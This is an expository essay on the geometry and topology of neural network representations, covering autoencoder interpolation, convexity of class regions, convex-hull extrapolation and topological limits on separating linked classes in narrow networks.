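Shortest paths also depend on how we measure the difference between two pictures. If we compare pixels, the shortest path from one photograph to another is a fade, so the shortest path through a generator's pictures may resemble a fade if the generator can produce something like one. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) compares paths in StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces. Straight paths gave distorted pictures, and shortest paths by pixel distance gave incoherent blends. Paths based on the features of a robust image classifier changed smoothly. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure directly affects the distances, so their theorem makes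 distances identifiable only once someone has chosen a measure.

### Training for good interpolations

Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, trained an autoencoder to interpolate well and tested whether its codes became more useful. Their method, ACAI, adds a second network, the critic, which takes a decoded mixture of two codes and estimates the smaller code's share, between 0 and 0.5. The autoencoder is trained to make the critic output 0 for every mixture, which it can do only if decoded mixtures look like ordinary reconstructions.

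One test of interpolation uses small pictures of a line that runs from the centre towards the edge. Only the angle varies, so the right path between two pictures turns the line steadily through the smaller angle. One score measures how far each decoded picture is from the nearest real picture of a line. The other takes the largest single change in angle, as a share of the total change, and subtracts the share each step would have on an even path. On a path of ten steps, an even path scores 0 and a single jump scores 0.9.

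Models often did well on one score and poorly on the other. The VAE's midpoints looked like real lines, but their angles did not follow a smooth or short path. An autoencoder trained with dropout, which switches off random units, tended to repeat the first picture and then jump to the second, and scored 0.74 for smoothness. ACAI was best on both scores, though it sometimes rotated the line the longer way between the two angles.

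These angles form a closed loop, which no continuous, reversible encoder can turn into a convex set. ACAI's nearly perfect paths therefore can't show that its codes fill a flat, convex region. The decoder must map points off the loop to the correct lines, like the decoder that maps each point in the plane to the nearest point on an arc.

Berthelot and colleagues then trained a single-layer classifier on each autoencoder's codes. For each type of autoencoder, the table compares the classifier's accuracy on house numbers, using codes of 256 values, with how that type interpolated between lines.

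| Autoencoder | Interpolation between lines | Accuracy, house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Midpoints often unrealistic | 22.7% |
| Dropout | Abrupt jumps | 25.1% |
| Denoising | Often a fade | 77.9% |
| Variational | Realistic, but not smooth | 66.3% |
| Adversarial | Smooth, but worse in the middle | 22.8% |
| ACAI | Realistic and smooth | 85.1% |

On one dataset, ACAI raised the accuracy of the plain autoencoder from 22.7% to 85.1%. The gains on other data were smaller. On handwritten digits, for example, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 99.0%. Berthelot and colleagues suggest that interpolation and useful representations may be linked.

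The other rows do not support a general link. The denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct pictures from noisy copies, often produced fades but came second on house numbers. The adversarial autoencoder, which uses a critic to match its codes to a prior, interpolated smoothly between lines and usually realistically between photographs, but its codes were no better than the plain autoencoder's. ACAI's extra training may have helped for some other reason. Lutscher and colleagues trained for jumps instead of smooth changes and got better clustering than with ACAI, so smooth interpolation can't be necessary for useful codes. Also, a single-layer classifier measures linear separability, which does not require flatness.

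### Controls for the midpoint test

The most useful addition would be to encode the decoded midpoint again and compare *f(g(h))* with *h*, where *h* is the midpoint of two codes, *f* is the encoder and *g* is the decoder. A decoder that pulls stray points back to the data produces a plausible picture whose code differs from *h*. The table shows this for the two ends of the quarter circle.

| Encoder | Decoder | Decoded midpoint | Distance from the data | Gap after re-encoding |
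|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Changes nothing | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.29 | 0 |
| Changes nothing | Moves points to the arc | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.29 |
| Gives the angle | Returns the point at that angle | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 |

Only the encoder that flattens the arc passes both tests. If the decoded midpoint is plausible and its code is *h*, then *h* is the code of a plausible picture. If this holds for every pair of examples, and the set of codes includes its boundary, the set is convex and therefore flat. In practice, one would divide the gap by the distance between the two endpoints, so that shrinking the codes doesn't lower the result, and compare it with the gap for real pictures not used in training.

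This control is uninformative when the prior already makes the codes fill the latent space. In the swirl example, both versions could pass it. It works best when the latent space has many more dimensions than the data, because the encoder then has room to leave the codes curved.

Measuring the smoothness of paths would reveal decoders whose output jumps. Berthelot and colleagues could measure it exactly because they knew the right angle for every picture. For photographs, one could measure the change between successive pictures using the features of a robust classifier, then take the largest change as a share of the total. A jump is not always a fault, since two classes may have nothing plausible between them, but a path that jumps is not evidence that the data form a single flat sheet.

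To check for copying, one can measure the distance from each decoded midpoint to its nearest training picture, again using features that a small shift does not change, and do the same for held-out photographs. If the midpoints are much closer to the training set than the held-out photographs are, the decoder is probably reproducing stored examples.

It would also help to decode random points that are as far from the encoded data as the midpoints are, but not between any two examples. If these look as good as the decoded midpoints, the decoder simply tolerates codes that are away from the data. The noise experiment of 2012 was a rough version of this test, and the midpoints scored better than the noisy codes. Finally, one could train the model several times and decode the midpoint of the same two photographs in each run. If each run gives a different plausible face, the straight line reflects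 the coordinates learned in that run more than the shape of the data.

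## Whether convexity explains generalization

A classifier has no decoder to turn the midpoint between two representations into a picture, but it does assign the midpoint to a class, so researchers can check whether the points between two cats are also classified as cats. If they are, a network might recognize a new cat because it lies between cats in the training data. This explanation requires that the region of feature space assigned to each class be convex and that new examples lie between old ones. Class regions are often roughly convex, though partly by construction. New examples usually don't lie between old ones, at least if "between" means inside the convex hull.

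### Natural concepts as convex regions

The idea that concepts are convex comes from cognitive science. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors represents objects as points in a "conceptual space" whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. He proposed that natural concepts (roughly, those that many languages have a word for and that people learn without much instruction) occupy convex regions of this space. If two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them. "Red or yellow-green" is not a natural concept by this criterion, because orange lies between the two and belongs to neither.

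Tětková and colleagues review the arguments for this thesis. A learner who has seen a few examples of a convex concept can extend the label to everything between them. Joining two convex concepts with "and" gives another convex concept, since the overlap of two convex sets is convex. Convex regions also result from assigning each object to the category with the nearest prototype, or typical example. The boundary between two categories is then the flat surface halfway between their prototypes, so each category's region has flat sides and no dents.

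Whether a concept is convex depends on the coordinates. The quarter circle is convex when described by its angle, but not in the plane. Gärdenfors's thesis therefore has little content until someone specifies the dimensions of the space. In a neural network, training determines the dimensions, so researchers can measure whether the classes are convex.

### Two ways to measure it

Tětková and colleagues use two scores. For Euclidean convexity, they take pairs of inputs that the network assigns to the same class and place ten evenly spaced points on the line segment between their representations in some layer. They feed each point through the remaining layers and record the share of points that the network assigns to that class.

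To measure graph convexity, they link each representation to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest path through these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of points on the path that belong to the class. A pair scores 1 if it is directly linked and 0 if no path connects it. This approximates geodesic convexity, since the path follows the data instead of crossing empty space.

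A class can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose a class forms two clumps on the same side of a straight boundary, and the only data linking them belong to another class just across it. The straight segment between the clumps stays on their side, so Euclidean convexity is perfect, but the shortest path through the data runs through the other class. A class spread along a crescent can have the opposite result. The two scores had a correlation of 0.57 across the classes that Tětková and colleagues tested.

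Neither score changes if all the activations in a layer double, whereas many curvature estimates depend on scale. Neural collapse can still raise both scores, because a path between two points in a tight cluster seldom leaves the cluster.

### Why the last layer is always convex

A classifier's final step computes a score for each class and passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities without changing their order. The class with the highest score wins. Each score is a weighted sum of the features *z* in the last hidden layer:

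$$a_k(z) = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

Suppose class *k* has the highest score at two points, *x* and *y*. Because the score is linear, its value at any point between them is the same mixture of its values at the ends:

$$a_k(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) = \lambda\, a_k(x) + (1-\lambda)\, a_k(y)$$

The same holds for every other class, so class *k* still has the highest score. For example, if three classes have scores of 5, 2 and 1 at *x* and 3, 1 and 2 at *y*, their scores at the midpoint are 4, 1.5 and 1.5.

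This proof holds for any weights, including those of a network that has learned nothing useful. *Deep Learning with Python* trains a small network on MNIST digits with shuffled labels. The network fits its training images increasingly well but never improves on new ones. Its class regions in the last hidden layer are exactly as convex as those of a network that classifies digits correctly, so convexity there cannot explain generalization.

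Earlier layers are more informative. Nonlinear layers still lie between them and the class scores, so a class region there can have dents or consist of several pieces. But even in these layers, we should expect convexity to rise with depth whether or not the network has learned anything, because fewer nonlinear steps remain to bend the classifier's flat boundary, as in the random networks that Poole and colleagues studied. An untrained network with a linear classifier on top would be a good control for this effect.

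### Results in five domains

Tětková and colleagues measured both scores in five networks pretrained on unlabelled data. They first trained only a linear classifier on each network's last hidden layer and used its decisions to define the classes. Then they fine-tuned the networks on the labels and measured again. The table gives the accuracy at both stages and the graph convexity of the pretrained networks with random labels.

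| Data | Classes | Graph convexity, random labels | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 0.13% | 47% | 84% |
| Movement from wrist sensors | 4 | 25% | 72% | 77% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5% | 60% | 69% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 13% | 85% | 93.5% |

The random baseline is about 1 divided by the number of classes, the chance that a randomly labelled point on the path has the right label. The real classes scored well above it in every domain. For blood cells, graph convexity in the last layer was 78% before fine-tuning and 99% after. For the movement data, Euclidean convexity was about 80% in the first layer measured and rose with depth. In the pretrained text model, Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half of the network, while graph convexity stayed roughly constant. Fine-tuning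 generally increased both scores.

Scoring above the random baseline is weak evidence of convexity. Random labels scatter each class over the whole dataset, so any class whose members lie near one another will score higher, even if its region is far from convex. An average of 80% is also ambiguous. It could mean that every segment leaves its class for a fifth of its length, or that two segments in five leave it for half their length and the rest never do.

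The effect of fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because different classifiers define the class regions before and after it. On photographs, the classifier used before fine-tuning was wrong more than half the time. Fine-tuning may have raised the convexity scores mainly by pulling the classes apart, as the separation view predicts.

To test whether convexity helps learning, Tětková and colleagues compared each class's convexity before fine-tuning with the share of its examples that the fine-tuned network recognized. The correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. They call this a strong association, but convexity accounts for only about 5 to 6% of the variation. They also combined classes from all five domains, although they warn that scores from different domains are not directly comparable.

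Even a strong correlation between convexity and accuracy would not show that convexity improves accuracy. Zebras, for example, look unlike most other animals, so their pictures probably form a distinct group in almost any good representation. That distinctness would make the class both convex and easy to learn. A better test would be to make class regions more convex on purpose, for instance by training on mixed features, and see whether accuracy improves.

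A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the work, said in a Technical University of Denmark article that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn" (Jensen, 2025). Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) report in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* that convexity in vision transformers also correlates with how well the models match human behaviour.

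*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes the concepts of the image model DINO as convex regions, with points called archetypes serving as Gärdenfors's prototypes. It cites Tětková and colleagues as support. But the Euclidean score used by Tětková and colleagues tests only whether the classifier's label stays the same along a segment. The point halfway between two cats could be unlike any possible cat and still count as a success, like the midpoint between the tips of the crescent in the first section. High scores therefore don't show that the data themselves fill a convex region, which is the unfolding hypothesis.

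### New examples fall outside the hull

Convex class regions would still help if new examples lay between old ones. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in practice they almost never do. In their definition, a network interpolates when a new example *x* lies in the convex hull of the training examples, which means that *x* is a weighted average of them:

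$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Otherwise it extrapolates. For points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball, they cite a theorem that the chance of interpolation tends to zero as *d* grows if the number of training points stays below

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For *d* = 100, this is about 10¹³.

In a 100-dimensional ball, a typical new point is unlikely to be inside the convex hull of even 10¹³ random training points, because nearly all the volume is close to the surface. If the ball has radius 1, half of all random points are more than 0.993 from the centre. A flat plane through a new point at that distance, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off a slice that fits inside a ball of radius 0.12 around the point. The slice holds at most 0.12¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁹², of the volume, so it almost certainly contains no training points.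 The training points and their convex hull are then all on the other side of the plane, and the new point is outside the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues also state that the chance of interpolation tends to 1 above the threshold, but the slice calculation rules this out, as does a result that Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, attribute to Pivovarov. The hull of random points fills most of a ball only when there are roughly $d^{d/2}$ points, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for *d* = 100. The threshold, which is much smaller, is roughly where the first few points of a sample begin to fall inside the hull of the others. This correction strengthens the conclusion that new points fall outside. The number of points needed also depends on the shape of the data. For a 100-dimensional cube, about 2.14¹⁰⁰, or 10³³, points are enough for the hull to fill it.

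Low intrinsic dimension does not solve the problem. Balestriero and colleagues drew points from a one-dimensional path winding through *d*-dimensional space, and the number of training points needed still grew exponentially with *d*. When they instead confined the data to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions to the surrounding space made no difference. Hull membership therefore depends on how many linear dimensions the data spans, including those it spans only because it curves.

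They then tested three datasets of real images. They passed the images through ResNet18, a standard image classifier whose last hidden layer has 512 features, chose some of these features at random, and computed the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images. For comparison, they used an untrained ResNet18 and random weighted sums of the pixels.

| Representation | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
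|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 10 features | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Pretrained, 20 features | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| Pretrained, 30 features | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| Untrained, 30 features | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Random sums of pixels, 30 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

The 14% for MNIST is uncertain by about 12 percentage points. All these figures are upper limits for the full set of 512 features, because a point outside the hull in 30 features is also outside it in all 512.

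Hull membership is a poor measure of how useful a representation is. In the last row, for CIFAR and ImageNet, more test pictures fell inside the hull with random sums of pixels than with the trained features, even though the trained features are better for recognizing objects. This may be because photographs vary greatly in contrast, so a few extreme training pictures can enlarge the hull enough to contain many ordinary ones. Balestriero and colleagues note that the network's features behave more like Gaussian samples than the pixels do.

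They also warn against judging this from two-dimensional plots. In any number of dimensions, every corner of a cube lies outside the convex hull of the other corners. But when they plotted the corners of high-dimensional cubes with eight common methods, including t-SNE, many corners seemed to lie among the others.

"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" concludes that modern networks extrapolate almost all the time and still perform well, so whether a sample lies inside the convex hull of the training data does not predict generalization. The argument does not require networks to be unusually good at extrapolation in the everyday sense, because a new photograph can be outside the hull and still look much like thousands of training photographs.

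### Interpolation along the manifold

François Chollet, co-author of *Deep Learning with Python*, uses a different idea of interpolation. He says one can morph any handwritten digit into another through a series of small changes, with every intermediate picture still looking like a digit. This path follows the data manifold rather than a straight line in pixel space. In his view, a network generalizes because its smooth function approximates the manifold and fills in the gaps between training examples. He attributes this "local generalization" mostly to the structure of the data and to dense sampling of it.

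The hull result doesn't contradict this account, because a new point on the quarter circle can lie between two training points along the arc but outside their hull. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) similarly suggests that for data on the surface of a sphere, interpolation would follow great circles. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) calls the argument over interpolation and extrapolation a "proxy battle" about whether networks understand anything, and says unclear terms make it worse.

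But Chollet's version can be too permissive. On a connected manifold, any new point lies on some path between two training points if the path can take any route, so the account excludes a point only if it also requires new points to be close to the training data. The account doesn't require flattening either. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example, with distance measured along a crumpled sheet, would generalize well without flattening the sheet.

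Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to test the idea directly. He trained several small networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, each with a last hidden layer of 128 units, and then an autoencoder that compressed that layer's activations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstructed them. To check that enough information survived, he fed the reconstructed activations into the original network's output layer. With eight numbers, and sometimes with only four, the network classified new pictures as accurately as before. In the compressed spaces of these sizes, nearly all test pictures were inside the convex hull of the training pictures.

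Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that the networks do interpolate. His figures are compatible with those of Balestriero and colleagues, who also found about 90% of test pictures inside the hull when they used ten features. But ten random features may leave out much of what the network has learned, while Bonnasse-Gahot's few numbers were enough to reproduce its accuracy.

The autoencoder is a nonlinear network, so it can flatten a curved representation while compressing it, as the angle encoder does with the quarter circle. The test therefore shows that a few coordinates are enough to describe the classifier's representation. It doesn't show that the classifier flattened the data, which is what the unfolding hypothesis claims.

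The test may also underestimate how many coordinates the data need, because it checks only whether the network still gives the right label. If ten classes form tight clusters, a compressor could map each cluster to its own point on a line, keeping the labels but discarding every difference within a class. Bonnasse-Gahot's method recovered the correct dimension on artificial data, but this was the dimension of the space from which he drew the class centres, and variation within a class might need more coordinates.

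### Closeness to the training data

With 16 numbers in the bottleneck, only about half the test pictures were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could test whether being inside made a correct answer more likely. He fitted a statistical model that predicted correct classification from hull membership and distance to the nearest training picture. The closer a test picture was to the training data, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, while hull membership had no reliable effect across networks and datasets. The link with distance was stronger in the better networks. The weakest ones, fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, did not fit the pattern for some distance measures.

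This supports the "local" part of Chollet's account better than the hull test does. But distance from the training data in the last hidden layer can reflect ambiguity as well as novelty. Training groups the pictures of each class together, so an ambiguous picture, such as a 4 that looks like a 9, may end up in the sparse space between two groups, far from the training data and near a class boundary. Being near the boundary could cause the errors, even if the picture is not unusual. Comparing pictures that are equally far from the boundary but at different distances from the training data could separate the two effects.

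*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports that a network trained on handwritten MNIST digits recognized printed versions of seven of the ten digits fairly well and the other three poorly. In other tests, its predictions got worse as the inputs moved farther from the training data. This agrees with local generalization, but the tasks were simple.

Chollet's textbook makes a much broader claim, that one should never expect more than "crude interpolation" from a deep learning model. Experiments on small image classifiers can't establish this for large language models, which learn from far more varied data and, as Freeborn notes, can solve tasks they weren't explicitly trained on.

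### Why the hull result does not refute unfolding

It would be easy to read the hull result as evidence against unfolding. If a network makes its data flat and convex, one might expect new examples to fall among the old ones. But these are two separate claims. Let *M* be the set of valid representations and *X* the training examples. Unfolding implies that every mixture of training examples is valid:

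$$\mathrm{Hull}(X) \subseteq M$$

Balestriero and colleagues tested the reverse, whether the hull covers the valid representations:

$$M \subseteq \mathrm{Hull}(X)$$

Either can hold without the other. The table shows this for four shapes, assuming 1,000 training points spread evenly over each.

| Shape of the data | Mixtures of training points valid? | New points inside the hull? |
|---|---|---|
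| Quarter circle, described by angle | Yes | Nearly all |
| Quarter circle, in the plane | No | None |
| Flat paper ring | Not always | Nearly all |
| Solid 100-dimensional ball | Yes | Almost none |

The ball is flat and convex, so every mixture of its points is valid. But almost every new sample falls outside the convex hull of the training set, because there are too few training points to surround it. Mixtures and new samples lie in different parts of the ball. As with Gaussian codes, the midpoint of two random points is much closer to the centre than the points themselves, at only about 0.7 of the way to the edge. The chance that a new sample falls that close to the centre is around 10⁻¹⁵.

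Most new pictures can fall outside the hull even when the dimension is well below 100. Suppose VGG-16 had flattened its data perfectly into an 18-dimensional ball, matching the intrinsic dimension that Ansuini and colleagues estimated. With a million training pictures, about as many as ImageNet has, the slice calculation still puts more than 80% of new pictures outside the hull.

The result does count against one extreme version of unfolding, in which ResNet18 maps its pictures onto an exactly flat, convex region of only four or five dimensions. Most test pictures would then have been inside the hull, however many features Balestriero and colleagues selected. But the result doesn't rule out a nearly flat region, because the hull test gives every direction equal weight. Stretching or squeezing the data along one direction never moves a point into or out of the hull, so a flat sheet with a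 tiny amount of noise in 500 other directions would fail almost as badly as a 500-dimensional ball, even though new points would miss the hull by very little. Measuring how far each new point is from the hull, relative to the typical distance between examples, would distinguish the two cases.

A network can also classify new examples correctly when none of them is inside the hull. Suppose two classes each fill a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, with the centres 3 apart. Almost every new example is outside the hull of its own class's training examples, but a hyperplane halfway between the centres classifies all of them correctly. The regions on either side of this hyperplane are convex, as Gärdenfors's thesis requires, and they extend far beyond the training data. Generalization here depends on the wide gap between the classes, and the hyperplane would work just as well if each class filled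 a curved shell instead of a ball.

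## Shapes that cannot be flattened

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as how many pieces and holes it has. A homeomorphism is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It preserves these properties because it neither tears a shape nor glues parts of it together. If an autoencoder reconstructs its data perfectly, its encoder is a homeomorphism from the data to the codes, because the decoder is a continuous inverse. The codes therefore have the same number of pieces and holes as the data. A convex set has one piece and no holes, so if the data has several pieces or a hole, no amount of training can make the codes of such an autoencoder convex.

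### Cutting a loop

Suppose the data are pictures of a cup on a turntable, one for every angle of a full turn. The pictures form a loop, and a network that stores the angle as a single number from 0 to 360 has to cut that loop somewhere. If the cut is at 0, the codes for the views at 350 and 10 degrees average to 180. The two views are only 20 degrees apart, but the average decodes to a view of the opposite side of the cup. Moving the cut only changes which views have this problem.

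Storing the cosine and sine of the angle avoids the cut. The views at 350 and 10 degrees become (0.98, −0.17) and (0.98, 0.17), and their midpoint is only 0.015 inside the circle, next to the view at 0 degrees. But the midpoint of the views at 0 and 180 degrees is the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every view and represents none of them.

A homeomorphism cannot turn a loop into a convex set, however many dimensions the space has. Removing any one point from a loop leaves it connected, but removing any two splits it. A homeomorphism preserves both properties, and no convex set has both. Removing one interior point disconnects a straight segment, while a convex set of two or more dimensions stays connected when any two points are removed. The weekday and month loops in language models could therefore become convex only if the model cut them or merged some of the days or months.

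A network could squash the loop into a thin ellipse, which would bring every midpoint close to the data. But the views at 90 and 270 degrees, from opposite sides of the cup, would then have almost the same code.

Separate classes raise a similar problem. Suppose one class consists of the numbers from 0 to 1 and another of the numbers from 2 to 3. An encoder can shift the second interval down to start at 1.001, but the codes between 1 and 1.001 still correspond to no input. Closing the gap completely would give the inputs 1 and 2 the same code, so no decoder could recover both. The disconnected image datasets that Brown and colleagues describe therefore cannot be made exactly convex without losing information. In practice this matters less than the loop, because a narrow enough gap would have no visible effect on interpolation.

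### Which layers preserve topology

Olah (2014), in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, worked out which layers are homeomorphisms. His main example is the layer tanh(*Wx* + *b*), where tanh is a smooth function that squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. If the weight matrix *W* is square and invertible, the multiplication by *W*, the shift by *b* and the tanh each have a continuous inverse, so the layer is a homeomorphism onto its output. A ReLU layer is not, because it sends all negative numbers to zero.

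Olah applied this to a disc of radius 1/3 inside a ring that runs from radius 2/3 to radius 1. Suppose every layer has two tanh units. If all the weight matrices are invertible, the disc stays surrounded by the ring, and no straight line can separate them. If one matrix is not invertible, it flattens the plane onto a line or a point, where parts of the disc land on parts of the ring. *A Topological Framework for Deep Learning* (2020) points out that no later layer can undo such an overlap. Extra depth therefore does not help, but a third unit makes the problem easy. By the same reasoning, a network with three units per layer needs a fourth to separate two linked rings.

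Olah doubted that the pictures of one kind of animal completely surround those of another, but he thought higher-dimensional versions of linked rings might occur in real data. He also noted that a network can do fairly well without fully separating the classes, by stretching the tangled part of a class very thin and misclassifying only that part. His two-unit network still reached 80% accuracy on the disc and ring.

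### Counting pieces, loops and voids

*Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) uses Betti numbers to measure how topology changes in trained classifiers. These numbers count a shape's pieces, loops and enclosed voids, in that order. A solid ring has Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), a hollow sphere (1, 0, 1) and any solid convex body (1, 0, 0).

A finite sample of points has no loops of its own, so each point was linked to its nearest neighbours, and groups of points at most two links apart were filled in. Counting links instead of measuring lengths makes it possible to compare layers that stretch the data by different amounts.

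One study used three artificial datasets with two classes each: nine discs in the holes of a larger disc, nine pairs of linked solid rings, and nine sets of nested shells. At least 30 networks of each design were trained until they made no errors on the training data and almost none on new data. By the output layer, nearly every class had become a single piece without holes, though the loops of the linked rings lasted longest. Most of this change happened in the later layers, and in shallower networks it was concentrated at the very end.

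The counts fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero, was in between. The table shows the same order for handwritten zeros from MNIST, in networks trained to distinguish zeros from other digits. Each entry is the sum of the three Betti numbers at the finest of three scales.

| Activation function | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
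|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The starting value of 525 depends heavily on the scale. At the input, the sum is 6 at the middle scale and 1 at the coarsest, so at the coarsest scale the zeros form one piece without holes even before the first layer.

Naitzat and colleagues attribute ReLU's advantage to its ability to map many points to one. Tanh layers should preserve topology, and Naitzat and colleagues suggest that tanh networks change it through rounding errors. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, the tanh of any number above about 19 rounds to exactly 1.

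But neither explanation applies to leaky ReLU, which has a continuous inverse and never levels off. Most of the leaky ReLU networks in the experiments on artificial data had hidden layers of constant width. In those networks, a hidden layer with an invertible weight matrix preserves the Betti numbers exactly, yet the measured counts fell. This is probably because two pieces count as one when the gap between them becomes small compared with the spacing of the sample points. Weight matrices that are nearly non-invertible would have the same effect. The counts therefore reflect distances as well as topology, and some of the difference between activation functions may come from how strongly each one squeezes the data.

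*Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (Shahidullah, 2022) reports a similar pattern for a twisted torus. The early layers of a small network roughly preserved the torus's topology and the deeper layers changed it, though the topological features seemed to last longer with an invertible activation function.

Simpler topology is weak evidence for unfolding. A solid crescent has the same Betti numbers as a solid ball, and so does a class that has collapsed to a point. If a class contained a loop and the network removed it, the network must have given some different inputs the same representation. That fits the separation view, in which classifiers discard variation within a class, better than the unfolding view, in which they smooth out a sheet.

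### Linked classes in narrow networks

*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) extended Olah's argument about linked rings to ReLU and other common activation functions. It used the linking number, which measures how many times one closed curve winds through another. To find it, one draws both curves with a direction along each, counts every crossing between them as +1 or −1 depending on the directions, and halves the total. The linking number is 1 or −1 for two linked rings and 0 for two separate rings, because any crossings between separate rings in the drawing cancel.

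The linking number of two curves cannot change unless they pass through each other. If two rings lie in convex regions that do not overlap, each can shrink to a point along straight lines without leaving its region, so the rings never meet. Two separate points have a linking number of 0, so the rings were not linked to begin with. Linked classes therefore cannot lie in disjoint convex regions. A classifier's last layer assigns a convex region to each class, so the earlier layers have to unlink the classes before the last layer can separate them perfectly.

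Their main theorem concerns two closed manifolds of dimensions *m* and *n* that do not touch and have a nonzero linking number. (Closed here means finite in extent and without an edge, and the manifolds must also be orientable, which excludes shapes like the Klein bottle.) The number is defined only when the surrounding space has dimension

$$d = m + n + 1$$

This covers a point inside a circle in the plane (0 + 1 + 1 = 2), two rings in three-dimensional space (1 + 1 + 1 = 3) and two spheres in five dimensions (2 + 2 + 1 = 5). A feedforward network with *d* units per layer cannot make such classes linearly separable at any depth if its activation function is continuous, monotonic (never switching between rising and falling) and applied to each unit separately. ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh all meet these conditions.

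The proof goes through the operations in each layer. An invertible matrix can change only the sign of the linking number, and a shift does not change it. A matrix that is not invertible flattens the space, which makes linked classes intersect.

The activation function can be treated as gradually sliding every point from its old position to its new one. Two points from different classes differ in at least one coordinate. If the function is increasing, the point with the smaller value in that coordinate keeps the smaller value until the end of the slide, so the two cannot collide on the way. If they meet at the end, perfect separation is impossible anyway. The same argument works for a decreasing function after a reflection.

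Folding breaks this argument. The absolute value turns −2 and 1 into 2 and 1, so the points change order and can pass through each other on the way. A residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input, can produce this fold with ReLU units:

$$|x| = x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The block has to make the change in one large step, because models that move the data in a continuous flow, such as neural ordinary differential equations, cannot unlink shapes. GELU, an activation function common in transformers, has a dip near −0.75 and rises on both sides of it, so it can fold the data directly. Attention can also fold the data. Ren and Lim give an attention layer two copies of a coordinate with different position labels, so that the weights of the copies depend on the coordinate's value. With suitable settings, the output is V-shaped near zero.

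Adding one unit per layer also removes the obstacle, because a ReLU network with *d* + 1 units per layer can separate any two classes that are finite in extent, include their boundaries and do not touch.

To test the theory, Ren and Lim trained networks with three units per layer on 6,000 points from two thickened linked rings. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 runs, with the best run in brackets.

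| Network | 3 layers | 5 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84.3% (92.8%) | 77.1% (92.5%) | 63.1% (92.6%) |
| GELU | 89.3% (92.9%) | 90.0% (100%) | 91.1% (100%) |
| ReLU, residual | 97.5% (100%) | 98.5% (100%) | 97.5% (100%) |

No plain ReLU network scored above 92.8%. This agrees with the theorem, but the theorem rules out only a perfect score and would allow 99%. If a network misclassifies a thin slice of one ring, the rest of that ring is an open arc that the network can pull free of the other ring. Olah expected that networks could get arbitrarily close to a perfect score this way. The ceiling near 93% probably has more to do with training, which also failed to produce the fold in many of the GELU runs.

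Training also complicates the results for linked spheres in five dimensions. With one linked pair, the best ReLU network scored 98.6%, and residual connections raised this to 100%. With ten pairs, the residual version scored 85.4%, below the plain version's 87.9%, although only the residual version can fold. GELU reached 91.1%.

### Extra dimensions

The usual reply to these results is that real networks have many dimensions to work with. Two linked rings in three-dimensional space can be separated with a fourth coordinate. If one ring is moved to 1 in that coordinate and the other stays at 0, the hyperplane at 0.5 lies between them. Knots can also be untied in four dimensions. More generally, Olah cites a result that 2*n* + 2 dimensions are enough to untangle any *n*-dimensional manifold.

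The condition *d* = *m* + *n* + 1 suggests that photographs rarely have this problem in pixel space. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension was 43. Two manifolds of that dimension can be linked in this sense only in an 87-dimensional space, while even a small CIFAR photograph has 3,072 pixel values. The estimates are probably too low, but the dimensions of two classes would have to add up to 3,071 for linking to be possible in CIFAR's pixel space.

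Ren and Lim looked for linked loops in CIFAR photographs, after projecting them onto three principal components, and found them consistently in 27 of the 45 pairs of classes. On one such pair, deer and dogs, all three activation functions that can fold beat all four that cannot, and the best folding function beat the best non-folding one by 1.2 percentage points. On frogs and ships, which were rarely linked, that gap was 0.1 points. The advantage disappeared for networks with residual connections, as the theory predicts.

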